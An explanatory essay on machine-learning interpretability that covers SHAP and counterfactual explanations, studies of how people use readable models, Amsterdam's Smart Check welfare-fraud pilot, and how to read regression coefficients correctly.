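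That change of race proves that the network's prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not rule out such dependence, because it reveals only some of the features that affected the prediction. Wachter and colleagues expect statistical analysis of many decisions to detect systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions can.

A lender can run the model to confirm that a counterfactual changes the decision, but this does not show whether the applicant could make the change. The search treats features as if each could change alone, but someone who changes employers for better pay also resets their years with their employer to zero. Wachter and colleagues considered adding a causal model but decided against it because such models are hard to build and unnecessary for finding errors in a file. Rudin objects that many changes can reverse a refusal,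 and Wachter and colleagues would respond by giving the applicant several different counterfactuals.

### Whether the explanations match the model

SHAP values depend heavily on the background data. If the lender compares the applicant with recent customers, who have been with the bank for an average of four years, the applicant's five years contribute −0.1 instead of +0.3. Those years now count in the applicant's favour rather than as a reason for refusal, even though the model has not changed.

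Correlated features are another problem. If the program fixes the applicant's age at 20 and draws the other features independently, it will run the model on imaginary 20-year-olds with 25 years of credit history. The training data contain no such people, so the model's outputs for them may be meaningless. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with averages that account for these correlations, but often assume independence to make the calculation feasible. When the averages do account for correlations, a feature that the model never uses can get a large value because it is correlated with one that the model does use. Coefficients can mislead in a similar way, since a linear model can give weight to a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome.

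Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, examined how often methods give different explanations of the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them (84%) had often run into disagreements. One interviewee described a refused loan where one method showed that a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another showed that it counted against it.

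The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to models trained on COMPAS data with seven features and on German credit data with twenty. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally greater on the credit data, and at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression. In a separate survey, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that people can manipulate such explanations to make a biased model look fair.

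Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Some of the six measure how the output responds to a small change in a feature, which for the loan formula is the coefficient. For years with the bank, such a method gives −0.10 and SHAP gives +0.3. Both are correct, because an extra year would lower the risk and five years is still worse than average. But a lender that can choose between methods can also choose which reasons to give, and an applicant who receives only one explanation won't know that another existed.

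*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values cannot in general show whether raising or lowering a feature would help a refused applicant, which is what the applicant is most likely to ask. In a model with a single feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two lenders use such models, with debt ratio as the feature. Both models give an applicant with a ratio of 40 a 50% probability of default, and both models' predictions average 30%, so the SHAP value is +20 percentage points at each lender. At the first lender, predicted risk keeps rising with debt. At the second, it peaks at a ratio of 35 and is falling at 40. Paying off a little debt would therefore lower the applicant's predicted risk at the first lender and raise it at the second, even though the SHAP value is the same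 at both.

The theorem covers every method whose values add up to the gap from the average and which, for a model without interactions, treats each feature separately. It applies to any class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further away, as neural networks can. A test might use only the value the method gives a feature to decide between two possible behaviours near the applicant. For any such test, the worst-case rates of correctly recognising each behaviour, across all models in the class, add up to at most 1, which is the total that tossing a coin achieves.

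Linear models are an exception, because dividing a feature's SHAP value by the applicant's difference from the average gives the feature's coefficient. For years with the bank, +0.3 divided by −3 gives −0.10. The sign of the SHAP value alone would still have misled the applicant, because the SHAP value is positive and the coefficient is negative.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP on networks trained on ordinary data, because a defender of SHAP could object that the theorem allows for strange models that no lender would train. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They then tested whether SHAP and other methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only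 inputs near the case being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images.

They propose deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. For ten features and a model whose output doesn't change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would find over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A search for counterfactuals also tests the model directly, so the theorem is not an objection to it.

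### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Selbæk and Hammer reasoned that an accurate explanation of a model should contain enough information to reproduce its output. They used 13 real datasets, 9 artificial ones and four kinds of black box, including boosted trees and neural networks.

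For SHAP, they computed the values for a sample of training cases, sorted the cases into about 20 bands for each feature, and averaged the SHAP values in each band to get one curve per feature. To predict a new case, they added up its heights on all the curves. They fitted only the overall level, so the rebuilt predictor could not learn anything missing from the explanations. They treated LIME in much the same way. They also tested partial dependence curves, which plot the model's average prediction as an analyst sets one feature to each of its values in turn for every case.

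The team first compared the rebuilt predictions with the black box's predictions on new cases. On the real datasets, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black box's outputs, partial dependence for 70% and LIME for 54%. When the researchers shuffled the heights along each curve, the predictions became worse than always guessing the average, so the scores reflected the content of the explanations. They then measured how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes in the classification datasets.

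| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of the four kinds) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Predictor rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer see this as evidence against Rudin's position, though they don't claim that it settles the debate. An organisation that keeps the black box and explains it with SHAP has an AUC of 0.917, which is 0.017 higher than it would get with the GAM, and the SHAP explanations contain almost as much information about the outcome as the GAM does.

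The same figures also support a reply from Rudin's side. The black box's advantage over the GAM comes from interactions, which a sum of curves cannot express, so the explanations leave out the part of the model that makes it more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer prove a version of this. If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary of the model, and it leaves out exactly the interactions. They conclude that explaining a complex model additively and fitting an additive model lose the same information. However, the black box still uses the interactions to make decisions. The GAM's curves are the whole model, while the SHAP curves leave a fifth of the variation in the black box's outputs unexplained.

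The test is also weak evidence about any one person's explanation. SHAP values always add up to the prediction for the case they explain, so even invented values with the right total would pass a check of that sum. Selbæk and Hammer avoid this by averaging over many cases, so they test the overall pattern. Their real datasets cover subjects such as diabetes, heart disease, spam and wine, but not lending. They left out a credit dataset because most of its features took only two values, which makes the methods hard to tell apart.

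They also acknowledge that an explanation can be informative without being comprehensible. A method that spread its information over forty features would score well on their test but be useless to the person reading the explanation.

### Explanations for a regulator

An incomplete explanation may still be enough for a regulator with a specific concern. In Blattner and colleagues' model, the regulator cannot process the lender's full formula. It sees only a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few features, and it can require its coefficients to have certain values. The lender may otherwise make its formula as complex as it likes.

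They tried this on the credit-card data with a regulator that wanted smaller differences in approval between ethnic minority applicants and others.

| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Boosted trees, constrained on the five features that best predict repayment | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Boosted trees, constrained on the five features most related to minority status | 0.0 | 0.103 |
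| Linear model with five features | 1.8 | 0.110 |

Both constrained versions of the boosted trees had a smaller gap than the linear model and also predicted repayment better. The regulator did better with features chosen for the problem at hand than with the features that summarised the model best. Blattner and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the regulator should insist on a simple model only if the difference between the lender's preferred model and the regulator's is harder to summarise than the regulator's preferred model itself.

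This approach works for a regulator that already knows what to look for and has the data to check it. Blattner and colleagues lacked data on minority status and had to estimate it from names and addresses. The approach protects less against errors nobody expects, such as the asthma rule, which the pneumonia team found by reading a model rather than by testing for an effect of asthma.

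## Whether explanations help people, and the case for testing instead

Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanation agree that somebody should be able to see why a model gave a certain output. Others doubt how much this protects people. They argue that a hospital or lender should show that its system decides well on new cases, treats groups fairly and keeps doing both in use. It should not give up accuracy to get an explanation, whether a list of coefficients or a set of SHAP values.

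### The argument from medicine

Requiring explanations suits some kinds of expertise better than others. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand from its loads, its materials and the relevant physics. Doctors often can't explain their treatments this way. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to use both drugs because they had seen them help patients.

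Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because participants taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the others.

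If measured results are better evidence than a plausible account, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because its staff can read it is taking a risk with its patients. It ought to show that readability benefits them enough to outweigh the extra errors. The alternative to a black box can also be opaque. A doctor who adjusts treatment for an older patient with three other illnesses often goes beyond what any trial has covered, and may not be able to say exactly how she weighed the facts. Researchers can at least measure a model's error rate and gradually reduce it.

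The asthma rule looks like a counterexample to the case for testing, since ordinary testing could not expose it. A defender of testing can fairly answer that nobody had tested the pneumonia models on the question that mattered, which was who could safely stay at home. But the team had no ethical way to run that test, and reading the model was most useful where a proper test was not possible.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to fulfil the hope that explanations will make health workers trust AI and show how it reaches its decisions. It calls instead for thorough internal and external validation. Internal validation tests a model on held-back cases from the same source as its training data. External validation tests it on cases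 from elsewhere, such as another hospital with different patients and equipment.

Others still see a use for explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a black box, but argues that they can still help doctors understand how a system behaves, improve the combined accuracy of doctor and system, and help doctors justify their decisions. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

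### What a refused applicant can do with a test result

Suppose the lender in the loan example publishes an excellent test report. Its model has an AUC of 0.85 on new customers, its probabilities are accurate on average, and its error rates are the same for men and women. The bank recorded the refused applicant's second missed payment by mistake, but the applicant learns nothing from the report. It would look the same with or without the mistake, because a few wrong files among thousands barely affect an average.

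*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) says that for people to contest a decision using an explanation, the explanation must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and there must be some way to challenge those claims and change the decision if they are false. For example, a refused applicant can dispute "You missed two payments" with a bank statement. Disproving "The model ranks 85% of pairs correctly" would take thousands of files, and the refusal would still stand.

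The comparison with drugs is also weaker for lending and welfare than for medicine. A doctor who prescribes lithium can see whether the patient improves and stop the drug if not. A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so its tests have to rely on the applicants it approved or on estimates for those it refused.

A lender can test its model and also give reasons for its decisions, so none of this is an argument against testing. The two conflict only if giving reasons reduces accuracy or makes the people who use the model worse at their jobs. To find out whether the second happens, researchers have to define what it means to understand a model and then measure that understanding.

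### Three senses of transparency

Researchers often call linear models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton separates three properties that a model can have or lack independently.

Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. The loan formula easily qualifies because it needs only three multiplications and a sum. A linear model with 500 features needs 500 multiplications, too many for anyone to keep the whole model in mind. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, because a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human abilities are limited enough to limit the disagreement. A tree's simulatability also depends on whether a person has to follow the whole model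 or a single case. A tree twenty levels deep can have over a million end points, but any one applicant passes through only twenty tests.

Decomposability means that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning by itself, as each coefficient in the loan formula does. This requires meaningful features, but a linear model often needs heavily processed ones to compete with a neural network, which can work on nearly raw data. An analyst who feeds a linear model hundreds of ratios, logarithms and products may match the network's accuracy but end up with coefficients that nobody can interpret. Lipton also warns that coefficients can change, even in sign, when an analyst adds or removes other features.

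Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a single best solution, even on new data. They have no comparable guarantee for neural networks. The guarantee for linear models is useful to a bank that retrains its model every month, but of little use to someone the bank has refused.

Linear models have a clear advantage over black-box models only in algorithmic transparency. They can lose simulatability if they have too many features, and decomposability if their features are obscure. Researchers still use these three properties. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by them and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still work through each one.

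### Guessing apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model changes what people do. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online in the United States estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model.

Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size, its number of bedrooms and its distance from the subway. Some people had a model that used only two of the facts, and others had one that used all eight. Within each group, half saw the coefficients and half saw only the prediction. The two-feature model was

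price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception near the end. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how they presented the model. Another group had no model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and saw the true price each time. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two were trick cases: a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices the invented apartment at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is more than any sensible buyer would pay for them.

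People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature model, whose coefficients were hidden. Participants with a model did better than those without one, but on average they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not, so they were worse at correcting the mistake. Their price estimates for the real two-bathroom apartment were also worse, and the people with no model did best.

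The other three experiments examined why.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the coefficients on catching mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse again |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

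The third experiment also measured more finely how far people follow advice, by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and moves to $900,000 scores 0.5. The readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model again had about the same influence, as did the hidden model when the researchers labelled it "Human Expert".

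Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people with numbers, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was. Another possible cause was that people who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price as their guess of its output, and stuck to it. The harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so that cannot be the whole reason. A single sentence pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed the difference and improved everyone's estimates. People shown the most detailed display, with all eight coefficients, did worst at guessing the model's output, following it and estimating ordinary prices, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

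The participants were members of the public earning between $1 and $2.50 for a task with nothing at stake, and a loan officer or doctor might do better. The researchers designed their trap by studying the formula. They saw that it gave bathrooms a very high value whatever the rest of the apartment was like, and invented an apartment to exploit this. They say this would have been much harder with a black box. Coefficients therefore helped people searching for errors in the model, as in the pneumonia project, but hindered people working through one case after another. A lender might reasonably show the formula to its auditors and a warning about unusual applications to its loan officers.

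### Whether people accept a model they can read

Some also hope that people will be more willing to use a model if they can see how it works. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the reluctance to rely on algorithms, even ones that outperform people. An experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an imperfect model more readily if they can adjust its output a little, but the participants knew nothing about how the model worked. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with a readable model.

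The 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. They could earn up to £5 for accuracy. The model was a GAM, and everyone learned that its predictions were wrong by about 80 bicycles on average, when the average number rented was 190. Half of the participants saw the model's curves beforehand. Separately, some participants could not change the model's predictions, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely. The first two of these groups had to choose whether to use the model at all before making 20 predictions.

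| Condition | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Could not adjust its predictions | 51.1% |
| Could adjust them by up to 50 | 73.9% |
| Curves hidden | 60.2% |
| Curves shown | 63.9% |

A little control made a clear difference, but the effect of the curves was small enough to be chance. People who saw the curves were wrong by 109 bicycles on average, compared with 116 for the others. That difference was not statistically significant either, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably, so a small benefit remains possible. Participants saw the curves only once, before they started, and got no explanation of individual predictions.

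Getting more people to use a model helps only if the model is good enough to justify it. Here it mostly was, since participants who could only accept or reject its predictions had an average error of 128 bicycles, compared with 100 for those who could change them freely. But 68 participants were more accurate than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions, so some people were correcting real mistakes.

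In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) studied what people learn from such curves. They gave 108 people with management experience a readable model of bicycle rentals and asked each for five insights a manager could use. About half got a version tailored to their own preferences, which made no significant difference. Both groups rated the models as highly useful, but their insights averaged less than 2 points out of 6, and most simply described the plots. The experiment had no black-box group, so it cannot show whether readability helped, but it suggests that feeling able to use a model is poor evidence of understanding it. Rosenberger and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses that could not attribute improvements in people's performance to explanations, and other work that found benefits when researchers fitted the explanation to the user and the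 task.

All of these experiments concern people who use a model. None put participants in the position of a refused applicant who has to find an error in their own file, so they don't test the argument about contesting a decision.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to combine a readable model, published documentation, bias tests and a live trial in Smart Check, its welfare fraud algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the system, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells its history.

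When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. In more than half of cases, they find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more real problems. Flagged applications would still go to an employee, and people would make the final decision.

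The city used an explainable boosting machine, a kind of GAM that gets its curves from boosted trees. It had 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. They left out gender and nationality, and avoided features such as postal codes that could stand in for ethnic background.

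People without technical training could discuss a list like this. The Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and advocates, objected to the use of age, among other things, and the developers removed it. The council still opposed the whole project, arguing in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that this did not justify processing everyone's data in this way. The city later gave journalists several versions of the model, and they could make up an applicant and see how the model calculated the score.

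But the list of features could not show how the model would treat different groups, because the features might still be related to nationality or gender. To find out, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year and had experts investigate the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The results depended on the measure of fairness used.

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
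|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against them were more often mistaken. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, no realistic model can make all of these figures equal. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also found the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

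The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for the other cases. On the same test applications, the gap in wrongful flags nearly disappeared. Other gaps widened, including the one between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction could also leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing.

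The city was satisfied enough to go ahead. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than a staff member could. In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The original model had wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, but in the pilot both biases reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones.

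The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable about performance. It describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center article reports that caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced them entirely, which would have left the city with no direct comparison. All the accounts agree that the city could not rule out discrimination. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023 for that reason, although the project manager wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

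A pilot of this size could hardly have shown whether the model treated women and men equally. Suppose it had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, or 22% more women than men. Even if the model treated both equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Testing needs many cases, and even more for small groups such as migrant women with children. In a live pilot, each case is a person who may be investigated needlessly.

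One of the failures was foreseeable without a pilot. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a cutoff score of 0.56 was likely to be too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cutoff. The organization has no comparably simple explanation for the reversal of the bias, even though it had the model and the results for each group. Anyone could read the model's curves, but they did not show how new applicants would differ from earlier ones.

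After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city had also tested them and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, but it had made no systematic attempt to correct this. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that the old process was biased too.

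## When a coefficient can be taken at face value

Journalists could read the curves in Amsterdam's welfare model, and the pneumonia team could read that asthma had a negative coefficient. It is harder to know what such a number implies about people. A common shortcut is to assume that the feature with the biggest coefficient matters most, which is safe only under several conditions:

- One unit stands for a comparable amount of change in every feature.
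- The reader stays on the scale on which the model adds, which for logistic regression is the log-odds.
- The features don't closely track one another.
- Each feature is related to the outcome itself, and doesn't merely help the model clean up another feature.
- If somebody plans to act on the coefficient, changing the feature would really change the outcome, and the coefficient covers the whole of that effect.

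### Units and standardised coefficients

In the lender's formula, the debt-to-income ratio is in percent and has a coefficient of 0.03. If the lender instead records the ratio as a fraction, so that 40 becomes 0.40, the coefficient becomes 3.0. The refused applicant's debt still adds 1.2 to the log-odds, and no applicant's prediction changes. But the coefficient for debt goes from the smallest in the formula to the largest, almost four times that of missed payments.

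In *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023) describe a model that diagnoses cancer if 0.3 × tumour size in square millimetres + 0.4 × a shape score + 0.5 × percentage growth is more than 10. Size seems to matter less than growth, but if size is measured in square centimetres, its coefficient becomes 30 and it seems to matter sixty times as much as growth. The sum makes sense in either unit, because each coefficient converts its feature into the unit of the output. The loan formula, for example, adds log-odds to log-odds. Huber et al. therefore go too far when they argue that a sum of such different quantities has no physical meaning, so its weights give only a "quasi-explanation". The mistake is to rank the coefficients, because they are conversion rates in different units, like a price per kilo and a price per metre.

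Standardising the features removes the dependence on units. The analyst subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. A standardised coefficient gives the effect of a change of one standard deviation, and it equals the ordinary coefficient multiplied by that standard deviation. With some plausible figures for the lender's past applicants, the formula looks like this:

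| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.8 | 0.9 | +0.72 |
| Debt ratio, in percent | +0.03 | 15 | +0.45 |
| Debt ratio, as a fraction | +3.0 | 0.15 | +0.45 |
| Years with the bank | −0.10 | 6 | −0.60 |

Debt now gets 0.45 in either unit. But this number depends on the lender's customers. If another lender used the same formula for customers with very similar debt ratios, with a standard deviation of 5, debt would get only 0.15, although both lenders would give any applicant the same score.

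Standardising also makes rare features look unimportant. Suppose 1% of customers have been bankrupt, and bankruptcy has a coefficient of 2.0. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no feature that applies to a share q of people is √(q(1−q)), here about 0.1, so the standardised coefficient is only 0.2. That is a fair summary for customers as a whole, since so few have been bankrupt. But for someone who has, bankruptcy adds 2.0 to the log-odds, more than the refused applicant's two missed payments did.

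*Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (Salih and Wang, 2024) objects that after features are scaled by their standard deviations, nobody can tell what one more unit of a feature does. A lender can fix this by dividing each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation before publishing the formula. It can also choose sensible units from the start. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) measures age in decades and smoking in packs per day in a model of stroke risk with interaction terms, because coefficients per year and per cigarette can look misleadingly small.

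### Penalised regression

With ordinary regression, a change of units alters only how the formula looks. With penalised regression, it alters the predictions. Analysts use penalised regression when they have many features, sometimes more features than cases. Training a linear regression then means minimising half the sum of squared errors plus a charge for large coefficients:

- lasso: λ × (|k₁| + |k₂| + … + |kₙ|)
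- ridge: (λ/2) × (k₁² + k₂² + … + kₙ²)

Lasso and ridge regression penalize large coefficients, and the number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso reduces some coefficients to exactly zero, which shortens the formula, while ridge shrinks them all without usually removing any. If a lender records the debt ratio as a percentage and its coefficient is 0.03, the lasso penalty is 0.03λ. If the lender records the ratio as a fraction, the same effect needs a coefficient of 3.0, and the penalty is a hundred times as large under the lasso and ten thousand times as large under ridge. Training therefore shrinks the effect of debt much more when the ratio is a fraction, so two lenders with identical records can end up making different decisions because they used different units.

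The usual remedy is to put all features on a common scale first, but there are several ways to do that. Larsson and Wallin (2025) write in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* that there had been almost no research on which to choose. They fitted the lasso to the same data twice, once after standardising the features and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. Both times they chose λ by testing on held-back cases and converted the coefficients back to the original units. On a housing dataset, one coefficient was −0.99 with the first method and −0.34 with the second. On the triazines dataset, the five largest coefficients under standardisation ranged from 0.028 to 0.17, and the second method set all five to zero.

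Yes-or-no features are especially awkward because they have no natural spread. Larsson and Wallin derive formulas for the simplest case, with uncorrelated features and no random error. Take 1,000 cases and two features that both have a true coefficient of 1. One applies to half of the people and the other to 1%. With λ at 100, the formulas give these estimates:

| Method | Common feature | Rare feature |
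|---|---|---|
| Ridge, features unscaled | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Ridge, divided by the standard deviation | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Lasso, divided by the standard deviation | 0.80 | 0 |
| Lasso, divided by the variance | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Standardising makes ridge treat the two features equally, but it makes the lasso drop the rare one. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation solves this for the lasso, though Larsson and Wallin warn that the estimates then vary more from sample to sample. A zero coefficient in a lasso formula is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't matter. A past bankruptcy or a disability may be missing from the formula only because few people in the data had one.

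### Log-odds and probabilities

In the loan example, the same 0.8 for a missed payment raised the probability of default by different amounts for different applicants. Over the whole range of starting points, the differences are large:

| Probability before | Probability after one more missed payment | Increase in percentage points | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
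| 5% | 10.5% | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 35.7% | 15.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 69.0% | 19.0 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 89.9% | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 97.7% | 2.7 | 1.03 |

A small change in an input changes the probability by roughly the input change multiplied by its coefficient and by p(1−p), where p is the starting probability. The effect is largest when p is 0.5, where p(1−p) is 0.25.

This doesn't change the ranking of features for one applicant, because from the same starting point, whatever raises the log-odds more also raises the probability more. But a lender can mislead people by quoting a single figure for everybody. The odds of default grow by a factor of 2.2 with each missed payment, which people easily take to mean that default becomes 2.2 times as likely. The table shows that this is about right for very safe customers and badly wrong for risky ones.

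Log-odds also make it hard to compare coefficients between models. Suppose half of a lender's customers own their homes and half rent. Among owners, the default rate is 10% for those with no missed payment and 50% for those with one. Among renters, the rates are 50% and 90%. The odds of default are nine times higher with a missed payment in both groups, so a model that includes housing gives missed payments a coefficient of 2.2, the logarithm of 9. If the lender leaves housing out, and missed payments are equally common in the two groups, the model sees only the average default rates of 30% and 70%. The odds then differ by a factor of only 5.4, and the coefficient falls to 1.7.

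Both coefficients are right for their own model. Housing and missed payments are unrelated here, so correlation doesn't explain the drop. In a linear regression on the default rate itself, the coefficient would be 0.4 with or without housing. Westreich and Greenland assume a rare outcome to avoid this complication, which is small when probabilities are low. Refused loans and serious illnesses often involve higher probabilities.

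### Correlated features

If applicants' files record the number of missed payments twice, under different names, any two coefficients for it that add up to, say, 0.8 give every applicant the same prediction. The coefficients could be 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 2.0 and −1.2, and all of these pairs fit the data equally well. Real features are rarely exact copies, but the problem gets steadily worse as they become more alike.

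Statisticians measure how strongly a feature is correlated with the others using the variance inflation factor, 1/(1−R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variation that the other features can predict. In linear regression, this correlation multiplies the variance of the feature's estimated coefficient by that factor. It multiplies the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, by the factor's square root. With only two features, R² is the square of their correlation.

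| Correlation | Variance inflation factor | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 |

Errors of this size can reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose a lender fits a linear risk score with two standardised features, the debt ratio and the share of available credit in use. Their correlation is 0.95, and each has a true coefficient of 0.3. If the features were uncorrelated, the lender's data would give each coefficient a standard error of 0.10, and a negative estimate would be very unlikely. With the correlation, the standard error is 0.32, and each coefficient comes out negative in about 17% of samples. In about a third of samples, the formula would therefore assign lower risk to heavier debt or heavier use of credit. The sum of the two coefficients remains close to 0.6,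 with a standard error of only 0.10, so the lender can estimate the features' combined effect well but can hardly tell how much of it comes from each.

Lenders with equally accurate models can therefore publish very different coefficients. Suppose lender A's formula is 0.3 × debt + 0.3 × credit use, and lender B's is 0.7 × debt − 0.1 × credit use. The two scores have a correlation of 0.98 across all applicants. Someone who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features gets 0.9 from either lender. But lender A would attribute 0.45 to each feature, while lender B would attribute 1.05 to debt and −0.15 to credit use. If the applicant asked whether using less credit would help, A would say yes and B would say no, and both would be right about their own formulas.

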